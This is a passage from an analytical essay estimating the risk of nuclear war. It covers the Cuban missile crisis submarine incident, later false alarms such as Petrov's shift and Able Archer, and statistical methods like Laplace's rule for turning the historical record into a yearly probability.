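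Arkhipov did not mention anything like this. But he was giving the navy's official version and was angry with the newspaper that had broken the story in 1995, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. He even suggested that if Savitsky had instinctively ordered a dive after the first burst of gunfire, nobody on the submerged submarine would have asked whether the aircraft was firing at it or around it. "That is war," he said. The commanders also had an obvious reason to leave a captain's panic out of a report to Moscow.

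The newest documents have not settled the matter. In May 2022 Russia's defence ministry declassified more than 30 documents on the Cuban operation. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* makes them available. Radchenko, who worked on them, told Meduza that he had hoped to learn more about Arkhipov but found nothing. He rightly says that this proves nothing either way. The Russian files on Operation Kama, the submarine deployment, are still secret.

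At least once, Savitsky probably believed a war might have begun and talked of using the nuclear torpedo. It is much less clear how close he came to firing it. Hellman suggests that if the reports are right, a chance of around 25 percent "would not be unreasonable", since one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. That estimate is too crude because it treats a shouted order as a settled intention, and by the fullest account the order got no further than the stairway. A crew would then have had to prepare the torpedo, and Savitsky would have had to stay angry while they did it.

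Radchenko's Engelsberg Ideas essay endorses another historian's judgment that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". This need not contradict Hellman, who was estimating the chance that Savitsky would fire, because a torpedo would not have led automatically to a general war. Firing it would still have been a very dangerous step towards one. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), a blog post with an extract from Plokhy's book, puts the warhead's yield at 10 kilotons, enough to sink or wreck the ships nearby. The American navy would probably have replied with nuclear depth charges, according to National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*.

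### The case that the danger has been overstated

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war, and both were looking for a way out. Radchenko finds no sign in the incomplete Soviet records that Khrushchev seriously considered a nuclear strike. When Castro suggested one on 26 October, Khrushchev was horrified and talked about it for days. Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War. Kennedy had served in that war and had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the miscalculations that led to the First World War. Both passed up chances to escalate when Khrushchev turned ships around and Kennedy did not retaliate for Anderson's death.

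Kornbluh, citing Dobbs's research, reports that on 24 October the Soviet ships supposedly approaching the quarantine line were hundreds of miles away and already heading home on Khrushchev's orders. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was referring to these ships when he famously said the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball", so that part of the story is also wrong.

Kennedy was probably willing to concede more. On the tapes from 27 October, he complained about the prospect of 500 sorties and perhaps an invasion "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey", and predicted that once the fighting started, everyone would think the trade had been a good offer. His brother made the secret promise about Turkey that evening. Given these remarks, if Khrushchev had refused the secret trade, Kennedy might well have offered a public one before bombing Cuba. His advisers were preparing to attack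 within days, but that does not show that he would have ordered it.

Stigler argues instead that Kennedy exaggerated the threat from the missiles. By 1986 the Soviet Union had about 45,000 warheads, more than ten times as many as in 1962, and the United States lived with them. This is a good reason to think that Kennedy could have tolerated the missiles in Cuba, but not that the crisis was safe. If the missiles were a small threat, Kennedy took a large risk for little benefit, and Stigler himself says it may have been the greatest unnecessary risk in American history.

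The reply to Radchenko's argument is that Kennedy's and Khrushchev's good sense protected the world only from weapons they controlled. Khrushchev did not order the shot that killed Anderson, and Kennedy did not send Maultsby over Siberia or choose the missiles on the F-102s. Neither knew what was happening on B-59. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes from interviews and declassified records that the submariners considered using their nuclear torpedoes more than once. The two leaders' restraint helped prevent that only by ending the crisis sooner.

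Radchenko partly accepts this. He told Meduza that a war could have begun before Khrushchev's instructions reached Pliyev, who might then have used tactical weapons in the confusion. The two sides are mostly arguing about different risks. There is strong evidence that neither leader would have chosen nuclear war, but only limited and mixed evidence about what junior commanders might have done.

The danger continued after Khrushchev backed down on 28 October. That day the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still recommending an air attack followed by an invasion, and American preparations to invade peaked on 15 November.

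### Breaking the crisis into steps

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by looking at how often its early steps have occurred. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. The first steps in that sequence had often occurred before without a fatal crash. Concordes had suffered tyre failures at between ten and a hundred times the rate of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank.

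In the most obvious path to nuclear war in October 1962, the United States attacks Cuba, Soviet forces there use a nuclear weapon, and the fighting grows into a general nuclear war. The probability of this path is the product of the probabilities of the three steps, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The probabilities also depend on the starting point. The estimates below start from the evening of 22 October, after Kennedy's speech and the Soviet ban on using nuclear weapons.

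| Step | Low | Middle | High | Chance of general war if only this step changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American air strike or invasion | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.9% to 4.5% |
| Soviet nuclear use, given an attack | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0.45% to 7.2% |
| General nuclear war, given local use | 25% | 45% | 75% | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| All three steps | 0.1% | 1.8% | 30% | |

These values are illustrative, but each has some support. For the first step, the high value is the top of Kennedy's range for the odds of war, and the low one assumes he would have made more concessions before attacking. For the second step, the high value comes from McNamara's "almost surely", and the low one assumes Pliyev would have obeyed the ban even under attack. For the last step, Allison and Nye both think local nuclear use would probably have escalated, but two frightened leaders might have stopped the escalation.

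The second step affects the result most. Moving it from its low value to its high value multiplies the result by 16, compared with five for the first step and three for the last. Studying what Kennedy intended would therefore improve the estimate less than studying Pliyev's orders, how his officers understood them, and whether anyone could have stopped a battery commander whose position was about to fall.

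The steps also help explain the participants' disagreement. Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, which is close to the first step alone. If the chance of an attack was between one in three and even, and the other two steps keep their middle values, the chance of general nuclear war was between 3 and 4.5 percent, not far from McNamara's one in 50. Dillon could expect an invasion and still put the risk of nuclear war near zero because he did not know that the second step was possible.

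Averaging the five participants' figures would be a mistake, because they were answering different questions and all lacked important facts. Hellman at first put the chance that a crisis like this one would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent. According to the Stanford University handout, he discounted Bundy's and Dillon's optimism because they had not known about the torpedoes or the battlefield weapons. That adjustment is sensible, but he still used Kennedy's odds of war as the upper end of a range for nuclear use.

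A long enough chain of steps will also make almost any disaster look unlikely. If an analyst splits the second step into five smaller ones and gives each a 70 percent chance, the product is only 17 percent, even though each seems likely. The low column has a related problem because it assumes the most reassuring answer all three times. That would be reasonable only for someone with a general reason to be optimistic about all three, such as great confidence in military discipline.

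A single chain of events also leaves out every other path to nuclear war, such as B-59 firing without an invasion. If the chance that Savitsky would fire was 25 percent, as Hellman suggests, and the chance of escalation was again 45 percent, the submarine alone created an 11 percent risk of general nuclear war. If the chance of firing was only half a percent, the risk was about 0.2 percent. Combining each figure with the middle estimate for the invasion path gives totals of about 13 and 2 percent, if the submarine and invasion risks were independent. The cruise missiles near Guantanamo might be part of the invasion path, but Maultsby's flight would add a little more risk.

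A reasonable working estimate of the chance of general nuclear war is 2 to 13 percent, though the true figure could easily lie outside that range. The lower end fits the evidence about B-59 better, given the stairway, the missing order and Savitsky's change of mind. Even 2 percent is very high for a crisis that lasted a few weeks. If Russia ever releases the Operation Kama files, they could change the estimate more than any new evidence about what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted.

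## Grading the later false alarms and crises

The United States and the Soviet Union never again confronted each other as directly as they had over Cuba. Many of the later near misses began when a machine, a military exercise or a research rocket made one side think the other might be attacking. Lists of these episodes circulate widely, but a count of the entries means little until someone has graded each case, because some alarms had several working safeguards between them and a launch and others had few.

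### How to grade a near miss

The most useful way to grade an episode is by the chance that, once it had begun, it would have ended with someone using a nuclear weapon. Investigators can narrow down that chance by asking what triggered the episode, which safeguards had failed and which remained, who would have had to decide to use a weapon, and how good the evidence is.

The safeguards that remained usually matter most. Suppose three checks remain, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing. All three would fail one time in 1,000. In a crisis, when everyone half expects an attack, each check might fail half the time, and all three would then fail one time in eight. The same faulty signal would be 125 times as dangerous, so it matters what else was happening when an alarm went off.

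Weak evidence is a reason to give a wide range rather than a middling grade, because a poorly documented episode may have been either trivial or terrifying.

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a survey for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes the five best-known alarms after 1962.

| Episode | What went wrong | What still stood | Who had to judge it | Evidence |
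| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Exercise data entered the live warning system | Separate radars, the president | Warning officers | Good, with official inquiries |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | A computer chip failed | Other warning systems, the president | Warning officers, the national security adviser | Good on the fault, weaker on the phone calls |
| Soviet Union, 25–26 September 1983 | A satellite system reported missiles that did not exist | Senior officers, the Soviet leader | Stanislav Petrov | Largely Petrov's later interviews |
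| NATO and the Soviet Union, 7–11 November 1983 | An exercise resembled preparations for an attack | Military chiefs, the Soviet leader | Soviet intelligence and military chiefs | Disputed, with key files closed |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Notice of a rocket launch did not reach radar operators | Tracking of the rocket, the president | Boris Yeltsin | Good on the launch, later testimony on the rest |

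### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979, data from a training tape about a Soviet nuclear attack got into the live system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Officers checked a separate network of radars, which showed no missiles. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to ask what mechanism allowed such incidents.

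Less than seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. At 2:26 in the morning, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before he was due to tell the president, he heard in a third call that no other warning system had detected anything.

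The fault is well established, but the story of the calls is less certain. Lewis and colleagues take it from a 2010 magazine article, and another account places the calls in November 1979. The story also makes the danger seem greater than it was. Carter was one minute from being told of the warning, but war would still have required him to order a nuclear attack based on a warning that the other systems contradicted.

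Both alarms therefore look distant from nuclear war, each with probably well below a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. They still exposed weaknesses in the warning system. NORAD tightened its rules on evidence after the first, but the second had a completely different cause.

### Petrov's shift in September 1983

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Petrov had instructions to report an attack to his superiors immediately, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

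Petrov doubted the report because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not detect their trails. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. It became clear that he was right 15 to 20 minutes later. He later explained that sunlight reflected from the Earth could cause false detections when a satellite was in certain positions.

The timing is the most worrying part, because confirmation took longer than the eight to ten minutes that leaders would have had, and anyone who believed the alarm would have had to decide without it. But Petrov's superiors could have reasoned as he did, and Lewis and colleagues accept that one of them might have reached the same conclusion. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to hit back, so its leaders would have lost little by waiting.

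A rough calculation with guessed probabilities shows that the grade depends much more on Petrov's superiors, the people we know least about, than on Petrov. Suppose half of all officers in his place would have reported a real attack, the general staff had a one in ten chance of believing the report, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, then had a one in ten chance of ordering a launch. The chance of nuclear war was then one in 200. If every other officer would have reported an attack, that chance only doubles, to one in 100. But if half would have reported it and the general staff and Andropov each had a one in 50 chance of making the mistake, the chance of war falls to one in 5,000.

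### Able Archer

In November 1983, NATO commanders spent five days practising the procedures for using nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet advance in Europe. The exercise, Able Archer 83, came when relations with the Soviet Union were tense. President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Soviet intelligence was also running Operation RYAN, a large search for signs that NATO was planning to strike first, and feared that NATO might disguise its preparations as an exercise.

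Those who think Soviet leaders were frightened point out that the exercise produced several of the signs that RYAN was set up to detect. In earlier manoeuvres that autumn, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. NATO commanders then moved to their wartime headquarters and tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. On 8 and 9 November, Moscow told its intelligence officers in London, wrongly, that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe also raised their alert level on those days. British defence intelligence staff later wrote that the Russians seemed to have reacted "in an unprecedented way".

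Other evidence suggests that the leadership stayed calm. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked at Soviet general staff headquarters, said there was never a war scare there and nobody believed a NATO strike was imminent. American intelligence agencies also concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Some historians think that Soviet intelligence officers withheld information that would have made an attack look more likely.

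None of these witnesses is ideal. A retired general has reasons to deny that his headquarters panicked. American officials did not want to alarm allies who were about to accept the new missiles. Much of the evidence for fear came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He could see what Moscow asked its officers to look for, but that doesn't show what the leaders believed. The Soviet archives have released nothing about how the Politburo or the general staff reacted.

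The two accounts may also be compatible. A commander who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of attack is sensible to put some aircraft on alert, and his superiors could truthfully say later that they had not expected an attack.

Even proof that Soviet leaders feared an attack during Able Archer 83 would leave the chance of nuclear war uncertain. For the exercise to end in nuclear war, they would probably have had to conclude that an attack was coming and then decide to fire first, while Andropov was in hospital on dialysis. Historians know much less about whether they would have fired first than about how afraid they were. A fair range for the chance of war might run from one in several thousand to one or two in a hundred, and only the files that remain closed are likely to narrow it.

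### The Norwegian rocket

In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights, and to Russian radar operators it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had written to its neighbours a month earlier that it would launch the rocket between 15 January and 10 February, but the message apparently never reached the operators. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch in front of him. A single missile made little sense as an attack, but there was concern that it might be meant to disable Russia's detection systems before a larger strike. Yeltsin and the chief of the general staff discussed it by phone for several minutes, until they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia.

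This alarm belongs with the American ones and was probably less dangerous than Petrov's. The equipment was working properly and tracked the rocket more accurately with every minute, so waiting made a mistake less likely. The Cold War was also over. Popular accounts often rank the alarm among the worst because it is the only one of the five known to have put a launch briefcase in front of a head of state, but a warning system is supposed to alert the president to a possible attack.

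### Two surveys with opposite conclusions

Lewis and colleagues list 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, three of them from October 1962. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying instructions. The French security analyst Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded nearly the opposite. He found that those in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use and some were very far from it. Gavin also thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

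The two surveys seem to disagree mainly about what counts as close. An adviser's aide said that during the Middle East war of October 1973, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration. She refused. Lewis and colleagues count this as near use because a senior minister proposed a step towards it. Someone who considers a prime minister's judgment a safeguard could accept every detail of this account and say that the safeguard worked.

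Petrov's decision raises the same problem. Lewis and colleagues treat it as an example of an individual saving the day, but it could equally be an example of the prudence that Tertrais finds. One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask what other officers would have done in his place. If nine out of ten would have doubted a report of five missiles, Petrov's judgment was a safeguard, but if only one in ten would have, it was luck that he was covering that shift. The results of drills and records of how other Soviet officers handled ambiguous warnings would help to answer this.

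Disobedience is less common in the Chatham House cases than the conclusion suggests. In the ten episodes after October 1962, only two people clearly broke a rule to stop a false warning: Petrov and Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning of an imminent Soviet attack, which was two phone calls a minute apart with three short breaths in each. The signal came in November 1962, after Penkovsky's arrest. Cowell guessed that the Soviets had obtained the code and did not tell London or Washington, although he was supposed to. The case comes close to being an experiment, because Penkovsky's American handler also received the signal and did report it. Neither choice brought war any closer. The handler's superiors made further checks, and the only consequence was that the Soviets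 caught and expelled an American diplomat.

Most of the other cases ended by more ordinary means. Separate sensors exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and radar tracking resolved the one in 1995. American diplomats helped end the crises between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001–02.

Some disagreements are about facts, such as what Soviet leaders believed in November 1983. But even if all the facts were known, both conclusions could be partly right. Suppose each of Tertrais's 49 episodes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear use, which most people would call distant. The chance that at least one would have done so is still almost 5 percent. Lewis and colleagues mainly find that inadvertent use is more likely than people had thought and that its consequences would be terrible, which could be true even if no single alarm came close to causing it.

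### Closeness and control

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who co-wrote the Chatham House survey, thinks that asking how close an episode came to nuclear use leaves out part of the danger. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that people are too confident that leaders can control a nuclear crisis, and that this confidence is itself dangerous. He also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. On this view, investigators should also ask to what extent those in charge could have stopped events.

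An episode can be far from nuclear war and still be badly out of control. During the failed coup of August 1991, the plotters cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off from his nuclear briefcase for about three days, and two of the plotters already held the other two briefcases. Nobody seems to have wanted to launch a nuclear weapon, and the commanders of the nuclear forces later said there had been no danger of losing control. But if a false alarm like Petrov's had come during those three days, it is hard to say who would have decided whether it was real.

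In August 2007 the American air force lost track of six nuclear-armed cruise missiles for 36 hours. A crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana under the wing of a bomber without knowing that the warheads were real. No one was close to using them, but the crew that opened the storage facility did not check the missiles properly, and three other groups then skipped their own checks. If each of the four checks had failed independently 1 percent of the time, all four would fail together once in 100 million cases. It is much more likely that everyone had become careless in the same way. Estimates that multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards can therefore make a disaster look far less likely than it is.

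The Kargil crisis of 1999, between India and Pakistan, was more worrying because it combined poor control with actual fighting. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, said he learned from the American president, Bill Clinton, that his own army had moved nuclear warheads for use against India. Sharif had reasons to blame the army, and its chief, Pervez Musharraf, said Sharif had known all about the Kargil operation. But if Sharif's account is even roughly right, the elected leader could not have restrained a nuclear force whose movements he did not know about.

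### The Kherson estimate of autumn 2022

The most alarming recent estimate concerned the deliberate use of nuclear weapons. In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces were advancing on the Russian-occupied southern city of Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that American intelligence saw a 50 percent chance that President Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if the Ukrainians encircled his troops there. President Joe Biden spoke of "Armageddon", and his government began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences.

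The 50 percent estimate was conditional on an encirclement so, as with the steps for October 1962, you have to multiply it by the chance of one. If that chance was 20 percent, the result is 10 percent, and if it was 5 percent, the result is 2.5 percent. This is the chance of an order to use a tactical weapon, though people sometimes remember the estimate as a 50 percent chance of nuclear war.

The estimate applied only if Russian forces were encircled in the city, and they withdrew in November without being encircled. The absence of nuclear use in 2022 therefore does not show whether the right estimate was 5 percent, 50 percent or 95 percent. The warnings to Moscow make the estimate even harder to grade, because they may have lowered the chance that the analysts had estimated.

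An agency's conditional forecasts can be scored as a group if it makes enough of them and enough of the conditions come true. There are far too few cases to do this for nuclear use. Forecasters also disagree widely. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers ranged from about one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

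Experts disagree even when they are given specific scenarios. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 experts to work through imagined crises between the United States and Russia, China or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and the experts estimated the chance of crossing successive thresholds, such as a nuclear alert or the use of a nuclear weapon in the region. The researchers found extraordinary uncertainty, which they attributed mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works. Governments still act on such estimates. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, said that even a rise from 5 to 15 percent in the chance of Russian nuclear use would be extremely serious. He was right about the stakes, but analysts may not be able to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent chance.

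The Kherson episode is hard to grade because the battlefield defeat that would have triggered nuclear use did not happen, the decision would have been Putin's, and the public evidence for the estimate is a journalist's account of secret intelligence. That account is good evidence that the American government was seriously worried, but much weaker evidence of what Putin would have done.

### Incidents that are missing from the list

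These grades apply only to episodes that became public. Lewis and colleagues warn that their 13 cases may be only the known part of a much larger number. Governments keep such incidents secret to protect their nuclear plans, and sometimes to avoid embarrassment. France, China and North Korea do not appear in the list, though *France* (Pelopidas, 2019), a study of how that country commands its nuclear forces, covers accidents and close calls there. Britain and the United States may look more accident-prone than other nuclear powers partly because they have released more information.

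Missing cases could make the record look more or less dangerous. General Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, described false alarms in the early-warning system as frequent. If he was right, a full list would be much longer. But it would also show that Soviet officers dealt with many alarms without starting a war, so the average alarm was less dangerous than Petrov's story suggests, and the typical grade would be lower.

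The missing incidents may not be typical, though. Those responsible for the worst failures have the most to hide, and a government might keep its one very close call secret while releasing a dozen minor ones. On the other hand, journalists and campaigners look for dramatic stories, and survivors may enjoy telling them. Without a complete set of records from at least one country, nobody can say which effect is larger. The known cases therefore give a minimum for how often things went wrong, but they can't be assumed to show how serious the failures typically were.

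### Why near misses can feel reassuring

People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from the incidents they know about. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who failed. In later experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

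Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise reports a follow-up study by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin that included professional risk analysts and members of the public. Both groups chose less flood insurance after a near miss with flood damage, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had previously escaped one by chance.

Seeing a safeguard hold is usually only slightly reassuring. Suppose you think a safeguard fails either 1 percent or 10 percent of the time and find the two equally plausible, so your average estimate is 5.5 percent. If you see it hold once, the average falls only to about 5.3 percent. You have also learned that the safeguard was needed, and if you had assumed that false alarms almost never happened, you should end up more worried than before.

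How a near miss is described affects what people do afterward. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as a disaster avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. People take fewer precautions after a resilient near miss, and a reminder of how much harm was possible counteracts this. According to an article on near misses from AIHA, an American workplace health association, the reminder only cancels the false reassurance. People who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who have heard nothing.

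The Cuban missile crisis fits this pattern, since Gallup's lowest reading of the fear of a world war within a year came some months later. But the experiments mostly concerned storms and space missions, and people do not always respond this way. Dillon mentions Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed the state after many people had evacuated, and when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm had only a minor influence on their decisions to leave.

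## Turning the record into a yearly probability

Grading an episode gives the chance that one night or one fortnight would have ended in nuclear war. Comparing nuclear war with other dangers usually requires its annual probability. Published estimates range from about 0.01 percent to more than 2 percent. Part of that gap comes from disagreement about the danger, but much of it arises because people have estimated different events.

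### Choosing the event

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. By that definition there has already been one, in 1945, and a terrorist bomb would count only if it led states to attack each other. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) instead asked about incidents that kill more than 10 million people within five years. In its workshops on imagined crises, the Carnegie Endowment counted any detonation outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, so a Russian test over the Kara Sea would count just as a strike on Kyiv would.

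The choice of event can affect the estimate more than the choice of method. *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Luisa Rodriguez, Rethink Priorities, 2019) includes a 2008 survey in which experts estimated the probability of several outcomes by 2100. Their answers convert to yearly probabilities of 0.39 percent for nuclear wars that kill at least a million people, 0.12 percent for a billion deaths and 0.011 percent for human extinction. The first figure is about 35 times the last.

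It helps to distinguish three events: any use of a nuclear weapon in war, a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people. A single tactical nuclear weapon fired in Ukraine would be only the first. A large war between India and Pakistan could be both the first and the third without involving the United States or Russia.

### Yearly and lifetime risk

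If the chance of war is p every year, the chance that n years all pass without war is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 85 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 23% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 57% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 92% |

Hellman puts the life expectancy of a child born today at 85 years. In his Stanford University handout, he compares the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war with the risk of skydiving, which kills about one person per 100,000 jumps. A 1 percent yearly risk is equivalent to jumping roughly three times a day.

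People often estimate the chance of at least one war by multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years, which is nearly right when the product is small and badly wrong when it is large. At one percent a year for 100 years, the expected number of wars is one, but the chance of at least one is 63 percent, because some centuries would have two or three wars and others none.

If someone puts the chance of war over n years at P, solving the formula for the yearly chance gives 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). A 20 percent chance is therefore 2.2 percent a year if it covers ten years, and 0.45 percent a year if it covers 50.

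### Counting the quiet years

The simplest estimate uses only the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Laplace's rule of succession turns that record into a probability. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it happens in the next trial. With no nuclear wars in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year. Dividing zero wars by 81 years would instead give a risk of zero, which is too confident.

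The rule follows from assuming that the yearly chance of war, p, never changes and that, before looking at the record, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For a given p, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row is (1 − p)⁸¹, so after those years the plausibility of each value is proportional to that number. High values of p become very implausible, and the average of p, weighted by plausibility, is 1/83.

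This starting point, the prior, is odd when applied to nuclear war. It puts the average chance of war at 50 percent a year, and it gives a 90 percent chance that the yearly risk is above 10 percent. Hardly anyone in 1946 would have accepted that. Eighty-one years without nuclear war correct most of the error, but estimates from other priors show that some remains.

| What goes into the count | Wars | Years | Result |
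| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946–2026 | 0 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 1945–2026, with the attacks on Japan as one war | 1 | 82 | 2.4% |
| 1955–2026, starting when Hellman starts the era of deterrence | 0 | 72 | 1.4% |
| 1992–2026, after the end of the Soviet Union | 0 | 35 | 2.7% |
| 1946–2026, with a prior that favours values of p near 0 and 1 | 0 | 81 | 0.6% |
| 1946–2026, with half of the prior on "it never happens" | 0 | 81 | 0.015% |

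The second-last row uses the Jeffreys prior. The last row uses the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's alternative to Laplace's rule, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* sets in its historical context. Haldane's rule starts with even odds that the event is impossible. This suits exceptions to a proposed law of nature, which may well have none, but nobody has a good reason to assume it for nuclear war. Still, 81 years without nuclear war cannot refute that assumption, and it leads to a yearly probability about 80 times smaller than Laplace's.

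Counting only from 1992 more than doubles the estimate, although few people believe that the end of the Cold War doubled the danger. The estimate rises because the shorter record contains fewer quiet years, so the pessimistic prior has more influence on the result. Anyone who starts the count later because the world has changed should also replace the prior with one that reflects what they know about the new period.

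The attacks on Japan should probably stay out of the count too. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) advise leaving out the first event when it sets the start of the record, because such a record is bound to contain an event. Rodriguez stresses another reason, which is that only one country had the bomb in 1945, so nobody could retaliate.

Sevilla and Erdil's main concern is that Laplace's rule requires a number of trials, but history has no natural unit of time for counting them. Suppose two seismologists have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil's solution puts the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, at T/(T + t). This barely changes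 the chance of nuclear war in the next year, which becomes 1/82 instead of 1/83.

The gap between compounding and Sevilla and Erdil's formula widens over longer periods. Over the next 50 years, compounding 1.2 percent a year gives a 45 percent chance of war, while the formula gives 38 percent. The lower figure follows more closely from the method, because 1.2 percent is an average over many possible values of the yearly risk. If the next 20 years pass without war, that will be further evidence for the lower values, and the estimate for later years should fall. Compounding leaves out this adjustment because it treats 1.2 percent as the known risk.

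A more serious problem is that the rule gives the same probability to every event that has not happened since 1945. It puts a nuclear attack of any kind, a nuclear exchange between Washington and Moscow, and a nuclear war with 10 million dead each at 1.2 percent a year, yet the last must be less likely than the first, which includes it. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version of the rule, like the original, is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait. So 1.2 percent is best read as a rough figure for any use of a nuclear weapon in war, and as too high for anything bigger. It is a separate question whether the record is distorted because only survivors can compile it.

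### Hellman's chain

The near misses provide more data. If events that could lead to nuclear war happen fairly often, and each has some chance of ending in war, the yearly risk is the number of such events per year multiplied by that chance.

Hellman made the first well-known attempt in 2008. To keep the work manageable, he considered only crises over Cuba and split the path to a full-scale war into four steps: an event occurs that could start such a crisis, a crisis follows, somebody uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting grows into a full-scale war.

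Hellman found three possible triggers in the 50 years from 1960. The first was the American missiles in Turkey, which helped to bring on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The second was President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the third was a later American plan for a missile-defence system in Eastern Europe. Three triggers in 50 years is 6 percent a year. One of the three led to a crisis, so Hellman multiplied by a third to get 2 percent a year. Multiplying again by his 10 to 50 percent chance that such a crisis would go nuclear gives 0.2 to 1 percent a year for nuclear use. Multiplying that by 45 percent, the middle value for the chance of further escalation in October 1962, gives about 0.1 to 0.45 percent a year for general nuclear war.

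The number of triggers cancels out of Hellman's first two steps. He multiplies three triggers in 50 years by one crisis in three triggers, which gives one crisis in 50 years, or 2 percent a year. Ten triggers would have given the same result. The estimated frequency therefore depends entirely on one event, the Cuban crisis of October 1962. One event in 50 years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in nine years to one in 2,000 years. Hellman also chose to study Cuba because a crisis had happened there, which makes the rate look higher than it would for a place picked in advance. He calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other path to war. Leaving out those paths does lower the estimate, but the numbers he did include could still be too high.

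His later work sets upper and lower limits on the yearly probability instead of analyzing separate triggers. Ten percent a year is too high, because the world would probably not have survived this long. One tenth of a percent is too low, he argues, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before war became likely. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises, and at least one would probably lead to nuclear war. To the nearest power of ten, this leaves 1 percent a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

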